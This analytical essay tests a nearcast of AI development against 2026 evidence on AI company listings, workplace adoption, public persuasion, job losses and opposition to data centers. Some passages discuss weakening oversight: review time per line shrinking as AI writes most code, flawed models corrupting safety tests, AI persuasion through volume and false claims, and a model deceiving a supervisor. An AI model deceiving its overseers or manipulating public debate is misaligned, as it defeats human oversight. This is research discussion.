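Investors still have influence through the share price. A falling price makes it more expensive to raise money and cuts the value of employees' shares, which gives researchers a reason to leave. Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive its customers' usage, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, so investors have already been told that delays reduce revenue. Sharma suggests that before boards approve a launch, they ask the finance chief to work out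 how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer contracts and pay. This is sensible, since executives will find it easier to stop a launch if they already know the company can afford the delay.

Disclosure rules have mixed effects on safety. A listed company publishes its results every quarter, so investors soon see a delay that reduces revenue, and executives have to explain it. Investors can also sue over misleading statements, which makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon a safety promise in an official filing. But lawyers respond by limiting what the company promises. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it "cannot assure" investors it will achieve its purpose. Anthropic declined to answer the newspaper's questions, citing the rules on what companies may say before an offering. A company that discovered something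 alarming in that period might hesitate to publish it.

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but only eleven days after listing, the company postponed its next training run by six weeks. The founders' control may explain the delay better than the patience of investors, who have not yet faced a bad quarter caused by caution.

OpenAI remains private. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Altman signaled in September that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own listing while safety risks were growing. As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to publish quarterly reports, but it still has to persuade investors to fund its next round, and outsiders learn less about what it promises investors.

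## How AI changes firms, governments and public knowledge before it is transformative

Organizations that already use AI provide some of the revenue that pays for this computing, and using AI changes how they work. Karnofsky's nearcast leaves out such changes. By the time Magma has a system worth worrying about, its own staff may use AI for most of their work, officials may ask AI for advice, and voters may learn about the danger from AI. His recommendations would then reach different institutions from the ones he had in mind.

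### Three possible orders of events

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes three paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks. The paths differ in what AI changes first.

On the silent intelligence explosion path, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very rapidly. AGI then arrives while companies, agencies and publics are much as they are now. This is close to Karnofsky's scenario, and Forethought's advice is similar to his. It says planners should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown, but can leave most other problems until superintelligent AI can help with them.

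On the turbocharged economy path, AI systems carry out increasingly ambitious tasks and speed up growth and research in many fields, but research still needs people. Society learns to handle autonomous systems by trial and error, some people become enormously rich, and many lose their jobs. By the time anyone can build AGI, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and different groups may be in power.

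On the epistemics-first path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If the tools are trustworthy, leaders who use them could understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large-scale agreements might become feasible. If the tools are bad, many people could be acting on misleading advice from AI. In either case, Forethought would give less weight to plans that depend on today's ways of making collective decisions.

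According to Forethought, the best case for planning around the silent path rests on two beliefs. The first is that progress toward AGI will be too fast for other transformative uses of AI to develop and spread beforehand. The second is that preparation matters most on this path, because the stakes are very high, few other people will be paying attention, and the background is fairly predictable. Karnofsky's defense of early arrival draws on both.

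Forethought finds neither belief compelling. Today's systems already seem close to systems that could cause other large changes. Technology rarely advances in big jumps, so systems somewhat short of AGI should be able to change a great deal, and people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. Planners may also have more influence over the early changes, which are easier to predict and which nobody can go back and improve later. Forethought suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture, though it doesn't say that focusing on that path is clearly wrong.

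The argument about jumps matters most, and it generalizes from other technologies. AI companies could produce something like a silent explosion by keeping their best models in-house, since outsiders would see only the modest versions. But Forethought also points out that, whichever path is most likely, people can influence the order, for instance by speeding up tools that help institutions coordinate. A nearcaster who holds the background fixed can't consider that option.

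### Two theories of what institutions will do

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the future without any AI system seizing it. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and cooperation. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labor's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

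Companies and governments have less reason to serve people if AI can do the work people do now. A company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that lets AI decide, and a government that insists on it falls behind a rival state. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. People might grow richer while having less and less say, or in the worse case might be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems use more profitably.

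Kulveit and colleagues don't expect one institution to fix the problems in the others. If a government taxed AI profits and paid an income to everyone who had lost their job, that would solve the economic problem, but citizens would then rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. They made this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and restated it in their newsletter of the same name. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, but think that benefits and harms come from using AI, which has its own speed limits. Developers first improve a model, then somebody has to build a useful product from it, then individuals learn to use the product, and finally organizations and laws adapt. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026),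 a lecture to AI researchers published in the newsletter, Narayanan says that the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun. When electricity came to factories, owners first put an electric generator where the steam engine had been, and this did not work. It took about 40 years to reorganize factories to use power wherever a machine needed it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people will stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking machines. So the main disagreement is about whether competition will make organizations hand decisions to AI faster than they learn to supervise it. *Gradual Disempowerment* is open to a different objection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence, though institutions in that much trouble might well interrupt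 it.

### Firms

AI companies are changing first. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of new code there at more than a quarter in October 2024 and well over 30% the following April. Google's figures are older and may be counted differently, so they don't show that Google is behind.

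Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic was assessing its own product and used its own models to make the ratings, but even half the August figure would be a big change in six months.

AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up software work by as much. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that the engineers understand well enough to answer for. He estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the work. If AI does that third ten times faster, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30 = 0.7 of the original time, so engineers work about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant code would make them only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two parts are growing, which would reduce the gain further.

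The same figures suggest a problem for supervision. If AI writes 80% of a company's code and its staff write as much as before, there is five times as much code in total. Reviewers with the same hours can spend only a fifth as long on each line. The company can hire more reviewers, accept less careful review, or use AI to review the code, and the last two are cheaper.

Magma would face this choice before it had transformative AI. Karnofsky assumes that AI cannot yet fully automate research, but Magma could still depend on earlier models to write its safety tests and read the results. A subtle flaw in one of those models could affect the checks on its successor. Magma's leaders would then have to spend part of their months of delay finding out whether they could trust their own tests.

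Other firms are moving more slowly. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit.

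This fits Narayanan's account of adaptation, and he offers a reason for it. His team measured the accuracy and reliability of AI agents over about two years of model releases. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might handle the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, so someone has to check everything. For now, the evidence from ordinary firms favors Narayanan and Kapoor. The evidence from AI companies, which are the firms a nearcast is about, looks more like the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

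### Governments

Governments use AI widely, but mostly to support their staff. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 AI projects at eleven federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Projects using generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. In Britain, 20,000 civil servants who tried Microsoft's AI assistant in late 2024 estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated a smaller trial, it found no strong evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

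In defense and intelligence, AI is closer to the decisions. In February 2024, American forces chose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria helped by Maven, a system that searches satellite images and other data for possible targets. NATO bought a version in 2025, and that July the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

This doesn't show that officials have stopped exercising judgment, and a count of projects can't measure how much they defer to AI output. The mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* has also barely started to operate on states, which still rely on human workers for most of their taxes and on human soldiers and police. It could start earlier in the security services, where a government may need to replace only the people who might refuse an order. Amodei shares this worry, and points out that American agencies can buy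 personal data from companies, which AI makes far more revealing. He proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

AI could equally make officials better at their jobs. An agency like IAIA will never have as many experts as the companies it monitors, and it could use AI to search their test results and computer logs for signs of danger. But the best models for that task would probably come from the same companies, so IAIA would need another way to check them.

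Amodei thinks early policy responses are at least a year behind AI's progress, since Congress can take several years to act. Kapoor and Narayanan are also pessimistic about American government, although their own recommendations depend on it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they favor resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over tight control of who may have powerful models. For resilience, legislators must pass laws and fund defenses, and agencies must work together. They concede that the federal government has done this poorly. They also concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can use a new tool without reorganizing anything first. A hospital might therefore face AI-assisted attacks years before it has learned to use AI to defend itself.

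### Public knowledge

Magma is supposed to share evidence of the danger with competitors and governments, which will help only if people can tell good evidence from bad. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they can. In the main part of the study, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. The whole project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement relative to people who chatted about something non-political.

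| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues coached them by letting them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. None of the human persuaders did better than the average for AI.

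The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of that partner's claims were false.

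Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers by about 7.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. They also found no lasting effect on donations. Participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, whereas few voters would give a political chatbot 14 minutes of attention. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change public opinion for long. AI persuasion could still matter just before a vote, or if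 people talk to the same assistant every day.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This study does not refute them, because people lose nothing by changing a policy opinion and very little by donating from an unexpected £1. But their prediction doesn't rule out AI winning support for weaker AI rules. Most people don't know which rules would serve them, so a company that wants weaker rules does not have to persuade anyone to act against their interests. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the makers of persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for. An AI company could therefore influence a debate about its own regulation without running a campaign.

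Fabricated images, recordings and posts are a separate problem. AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and some political campaigns reportedly use it to text with voters. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. Even if it never does, familiarity with fakes makes real evidence easier to dismiss. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. If Magma published a recording of its model deceiving a supervisor, a competitor could claim that Magma had faked it.

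AI may also help people forecast events. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not meaningfully beat trained human forecasters at geopolitical events such as elections, because expert teams with simple tools can already extract nearly all the useful information available. ForecastBench, which regularly compares AI and human forecasters, uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that then occurs scores 0.09. In October 2025 the best human forecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101. A straight-line projection at the time showed AI matching the best humans around November 2026.

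AI that only matched teams of expert forecasters would be consistent with that prediction, but it could still change how governments work. Few officials have access to such a team, and AI could give any official an estimate of similar quality within minutes. The risk is that officials in several ministries would consult the same model and mistake its matching answers for independent confirmation.

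### Which assumptions fail first

Each view of the future undermines a different part of Karnofsky's scenario.

| View | First assumption to fail | What a planner would do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | IAIA has had time to earn governments' trust | Prepare automated safety research and slowdown agreements beforehand |
| Turbocharged economy | The same kinds of people govern, with the same priorities | Build support across parties and set rules for AI agents early |
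| Epistemics first | People judge Magma's evidence as they would have in 2022 | Arrange independent ways to check the evidence |
| Gradual disempowerment | The people formally in charge make the real decisions | Track which decisions AI makes and keep the means to reverse them |
| AI as normal technology | One company's choices over a few months are decisive | Spend more on resilience and on how people use AI |

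The last row makes it hard to use Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to defend a nearcast. Karnofsky needs institutions to move slowly, as they argue, in order to hold politics fixed, but the same reasoning implies that a breakthrough inside Magma would take a long time to transform anything. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years however clever the drug's designer is. He allows that his framework might stop working after a sudden jump in progress, for example if AI began to improve itself, though he doubts that such a jump would have the automatic effects that many AI researchers expect.

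The evidence so far does not fit any single row. AI companies have changed how they work within about a year, while legislatures and most ordinary firms have changed much less. If this continues, Magma would depend heavily on its own models during the decisive period, while the governments around it would still be organized much as they were in 2022. Karnofsky's picture of governments may therefore stay accurate longer than his picture of Magma, although how officials and voters learn about AI could change faster than how the state is organized.

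Planners should treat this view as tentative, because social predictions have a poor record. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote an essay in 2021 that was strikingly accurate about AI technology up to 2026 but, as he has conceded, mostly wrong about even the direction of its social effects. Tracking indicators is more useful here than forecasting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Magma could start by recording how often a person overrules the AI's recommendation in its own decisions, and how long that person spends reviewing the recommendation first.

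## Job losses and the politics they produce

On Forethought's turbocharged economy path, many people lose their jobs to AI before anyone can build AGI. Karnofsky's nearcast includes no political consequences from such losses. For job losses to have political consequences, AI would have to do tasks that people are now paid for, and employers would have to respond by employing fewer people instead of producing more. Workers would have to notice, blame AI, and vote or organize in response. Politicians would then have to pass laws that affect AI developers. Any of these steps can fail. The early steps are also not always necessary, because people can vote or organize out of fear for jobs that AI has not taken.

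### Hiring and layoffs up to December 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divides them into five groups. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

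The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than dismissing more. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% overall, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no economy-wide displacement. A large gap in a small group may barely affect total employment. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 2% of all employees, losing 19% of them would remove less than 0.4% of jobs over three and a half years.

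Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

The main rival explanation is remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners from a distance, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs exposed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested AI and remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was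 often statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming stresses that junior hiring began to fall several months before ChatGPT existed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after controlling for remote work and was still widening in mid-2026, which a one-time shift to remote work would not obviously explain. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labor market as a whole.

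Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group many people consider most vulnerable. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. This is compatible with the payroll gap, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop is missing from an exposed occupation without being unemployed.

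Newer figures are also mixed. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in Thanksgiving week, the lowest since 1969, although the holiday probably reduced the number. Job cut announcements rose 71% in November. Procter & Gamble and Allstate hinted that AI was behind large cuts, an explanation that until then had come mostly from technology companies.

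German managers expect the effect on beginners to grow. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of entry-level staff. The researchers also asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, with the work randomly described as either standardized or complex. Managers who read about complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner.

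AI has probably reduced hiring of some beginners, though perhaps by much less than 19%. Mass layoffs have not happened.

### Fear without layoffs

KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a ZipRecruiter survey in which 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. If remote work is the real cause of their difficulty finding jobs, many of them are wrong to blame AI, but that belief can still influence their votes. Executives encourage the belief. Fairlie and Wu cite Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. They also cite Altman's later remark that he had expected more displacement by now.

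Widespread fear of automation may last for years without leading to legislation. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) cites a 2017 Pew survey in which 72% of Americans feared a future where computers and robots could do more human jobs, and 85% favored restricting machines to hazardous work. Congress passed no such restriction. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The two polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether fear has grown.

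Exposure to automation seems to increase workers' fear of being replaced only slightly. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* estimates that one standard deviation more exposure to robots made workers in Norway 2.6% more likely to say they feared replacement by a machine.

### How robots affected earlier elections

Frey and colleagues tested whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They measured each American district's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, so a district full of car factories would score higher than one full of hotels. They compared the rise in exposure with the change in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016, controlling for trade, offshoring and demographic differences. Because local conditions might affect both robot adoption and votes, they also predicted exposure from each area's historical industries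 and robot adoption in other countries.

Trump gained more where robots had spread more. "Political Machinery: Did Robots Swing the 2016 US Presidential Election?" estimates that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not risen in the years just before the election. Trump won each state by less than one percentage point. Fewer than one voter in 200 would have had to switch sides to reverse the result, so many other modest influences could also have been decisive.

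Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Because automation may already have pushed some voters out of earlier jobs, they estimated which occupations each person would probably have held before automation. They measured exposure by combining these estimates with how easily machines could do those occupations and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers controlled for nativism, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalization. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that exposed people were less satisfied with government and felt less able to influence politics.

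Neither study shows that voters chose a party because it promised to restrict robots. Trump campaigned mainly on trade and immigration, and many of the European parties campaigned mainly on immigration. The evidence that automation affects votes is therefore stronger than the evidence that those votes affect technology policy. Stanig told PsyPost that he and his colleagues suspect the decline of labor unions partly explains why the reaction was right-wing. If so, the political direction of a backlash against AI may depend on which organizations are ready to lead it.

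Workers who attacked the machines did worse. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machinery between 1811 and 1813. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and factories continued to spread.

### Whether office workers would react the same way

Robots affected particular industrial towns, where losing a factory also hurt shops and house prices. Many office jobs exposed to AI are in large cities with other employers. A 50-year-old who loses a job knows what happened, but a 23-year-old whom nobody hires can't be sure that AI was the reason. Young people also vote less. So far, then, the political reaction to AI should be weaker than the reaction to robots.

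But office workers are better educated than most factory workers and more likely to vote, and many of them know how to lobby. They have also used the technology that might replace them, while few voters in 2016 had seen an industrial robot. If older office workers start to lose their jobs, they may direct their anger more directly at AI companies.

The AI boom is also creating jobs for the kind of worker that robots displaced. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because companies were building data centers. Some of the voters who reacted against automation in 2016 may therefore have a reason to oppose slowing AI.

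### What politicians and companies propose

The proposals differ in how much they would affect AI development.

| Measure | Example | Direct effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff reporting | Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner's 2025 bill would make large companies report AI-related job cuts to the Labor Department | None |
| Limits on automated firing | California's No Robo Bosses bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have banned firing someone on an AI system's decision alone | None |
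| Automation tax | Amodei suggested in 2025 taking perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models | Small at that rate |
| Wage insurance | Until 2022, some older Americans who lost jobs to trade and took lower-paid ones could receive half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years | None |
| Wealth fund | Altman proposed in 2021 that large companies hand over 2.5% of their value each year in shares | Unclear |

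Layoff reports would help legislators see what is happening, but companies can't easily report people they never hired. The Hawley-Warner bill would also count positions left unfilled because of AI, but managers would have to guess that number and have little reason to volunteer it. When New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, no employer answered yes in the first few months.

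Under California lawmakers' proposed ban on firing by AI alone, an employer could still replace a department with AI as long as a manager approved the dismissals.

A 3% tax on Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion would raise about $2.4 billion a year. The company spent almost eight times as much on compute and infrastructure in nine months, so the tax would hardly slow it. A much higher tax would reduce the revenue that pays for new data centers and could slow AI progress, especially if it applied to every developer. Bocconi University quotes Colantone as saying firms that adopt robots are successful and produce resources that could pay for redistribution. This gives governments a reason to tax AI companies' gains without trying to limit them.

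Altman's wealth fund could create support for faster development. At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, a 2.5% levy would transfer $37.5 billion in shares each year, or roughly $140 for every American adult. Voters who received dividends from the fund would lose money if a safety delay reduced the company's value. The fund would not need any say in the company's decisions, unlike a government that takes a stake to gain control.

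### What this does to a safety plan

Workers and people worried about an AI catastrophe want some of the same things. If Magma holds back a finished system for a year, nobody loses a job to it that year. Unions might therefore support a law that made every company wait, which would raise *d* for Magma's rivals.

But the two groups disagree about which activities matter. Workers lose jobs when companies deploy AI across the economy, while much of the danger in Karnofsky's scenario comes earlier, when a company trains a system and uses it for research. An AI that only speeds up Magma's own research displaces few people outside the company, so a coalition built around jobs could accept a law that doesn't restrict internal use. It might also oppose Magma in the second phase, when Magma wants to deploy aligned AI widely for defense. Safety advocates who want such allies should raise internal use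 at the start, perhaps by supporting wage insurance in exchange for unions' support for mandatory testing.

Political attention to job losses could also crowd out attention to catastrophic risk. In experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risks from AI did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms. This is some evidence that people can worry about both, though the experiments did not test whether concern about jobs reduces concern about catastrophe. Legislators' time is more limited than public concern, and a committee that spends a year on layoffs has less time to write rules on testing AI models. Staff hired to count lost jobs are also unlikely to know how to check a model for deception.

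Governments might also send people money. In March 2020, 3.3 million Americans claimed unemployment benefits in one week as the pandemic closed businesses, and within days Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package. Politicians can do this without understanding AI, and AI companies may welcome it, since compensated workers have less reason to demand a slowdown. But officials would still have no power over a company's models, so a company choosing between technical work and building state capacity would not count this response as the state stepping in. A planner should therefore estimate the chance of each kind of law separately, and not assume that rising anger about jobs makes AI regulation more likely.

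### Whether it comes in time

The gap in young workers' employment widened by four percentage points between July 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 28% in mid-2028. If the workers concerned make up 2% of employees, as in the earlier example, the loss would still be under 0.6% of all jobs. Frustration about the cost of living was also one reason the Republicans lost the November 2026 midterm elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). On current trends, if transformative AI arrives within two years, large-scale job displacement probably won't reshape politics before then.

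The trend could break as AI systems become able to do longer tasks. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before new jobs do, so the early political reaction could be harsher than the eventual effect on employment would justify. Fear of layoffs may also change how people vote before layoffs themselves do.

In a sudden takeoff, the largest job losses would follow Magma's breakthrough. The politics of job loss would then do little to lengthen Magma's delay, but could affect how it deploys its system afterwards. If AI instead improves gradually over five or ten years, voters could elect several governments in response to job losses before the decisive period begins. The nearcast's conclusions would then depend on the assumption that these losses have no political effect.

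If the payroll data show the gap spreading to workers in their thirties, or employers moving from hiring less to dismissing more, legislators may want to act quickly. Safety advocates would need to have drafted rules on testing and internal use by then, because a hurried Congress is more likely to add an existing proposal to a jobs bill than to write a new one.

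## Public opposition to AI

Dislike of AI can constrain a developer only if enough people care about the issue to act on it, which political scientists call salience. They then have to organize and find a decision they can influence, such as a building permit, a grid connection, a primary election or a ballot measure. A town council can stop a data center by itself, without the majority in Congress that a jobs bill needs.

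Public opposition can stop a project quickly where someone already has the power to refuse it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) describes a February 2026 council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, where more than 300 people came to a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to stop a small data center less than two weeks after the plan became public. Magma, the AI company in Karnofsky's nearcast, never has to ask anyone's permission to build.

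### Concern and priority

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they are more excited than concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, with most of the rise in the first year after ChatGPT's release, and was 50% in a June 2025 survey of about 5,000 adults. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections said AI would do society more harm than good. NBC asked a different question of a different group, so its result doesn't establish that concern rose after 2025.

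Opinion on data centers has moved faster. In an August 2026 poll by Heatmap and Embold Research, 75% of Americans said they would oppose one near where they live, up from a roughly even split a year earlier, according to Random Length News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports 65% opposition in their own sample of 1,000 adults that month, with 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

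Polls disagree far more widely about how much this matters to voters. In the NBC exit poll, 23% called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (quoted in Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

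Both results can be true, because a voter can call five things a major factor but name only one as the most important. Buchanan's figure is probably the better guide to whether a member of Congress will lose a seat over AI. It is little help in predicting votes on ballot measures, where voters decide a single question and don't have to rank it against the price of gasoline.

### Data centers

Jefferson Public Radio reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026, and that more than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned or suspended data center construction. In July, New York's governor paused state permits for any data center that would draw 50 megawatts or more.

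Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Heatmap, which counts only cancellations, found at least $260 billion worth in the first nine months of the year, about half of it between July and September.

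These sums are hard to interpret. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But a developer who loses one site can apply for another, so a canceled project does not necessarily mean less computing power gets built. The money would also have been spent over several years, so it is misleading to subtract $260 billion from the largest technology companies' planned spending for 2026, which rose all year.

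On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that favored limits won 40. Voters passed 27 restrictions, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*), and defeated 13 proposals that would have helped or endorsed construction. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Many of the binding ones apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, and in many cases state law protects projects that already have approval (National Law Review 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). Developers have also sued, and Hill County, Texas, withdrew a one-year ban after one such lawsuit (TechRadar 2026, *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*).

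Texas went furthest among the states with a large building program. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any of them moved forward (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The state then took several steps with different scopes, which news reports often treat as a single freeze.

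| Step | What it covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT stopped its first group study of large power users and stopped letting new sites switch on (August 3) | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more | No public sign that it had ended by November 28 |
| ERCOT asked about water, power, subsidies and effects on neighbors | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 megawatts or more that had not yet switched on | 95% had replied by December 3 |
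| The state environmental agency stopped issuing permits (September 21) | Data centers that needed those permits | Over by November 16 |

The first and third rows come from National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, and the 25-megawatt threshold comes from Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) gives the response rate and reports that only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to publish their answers. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10.

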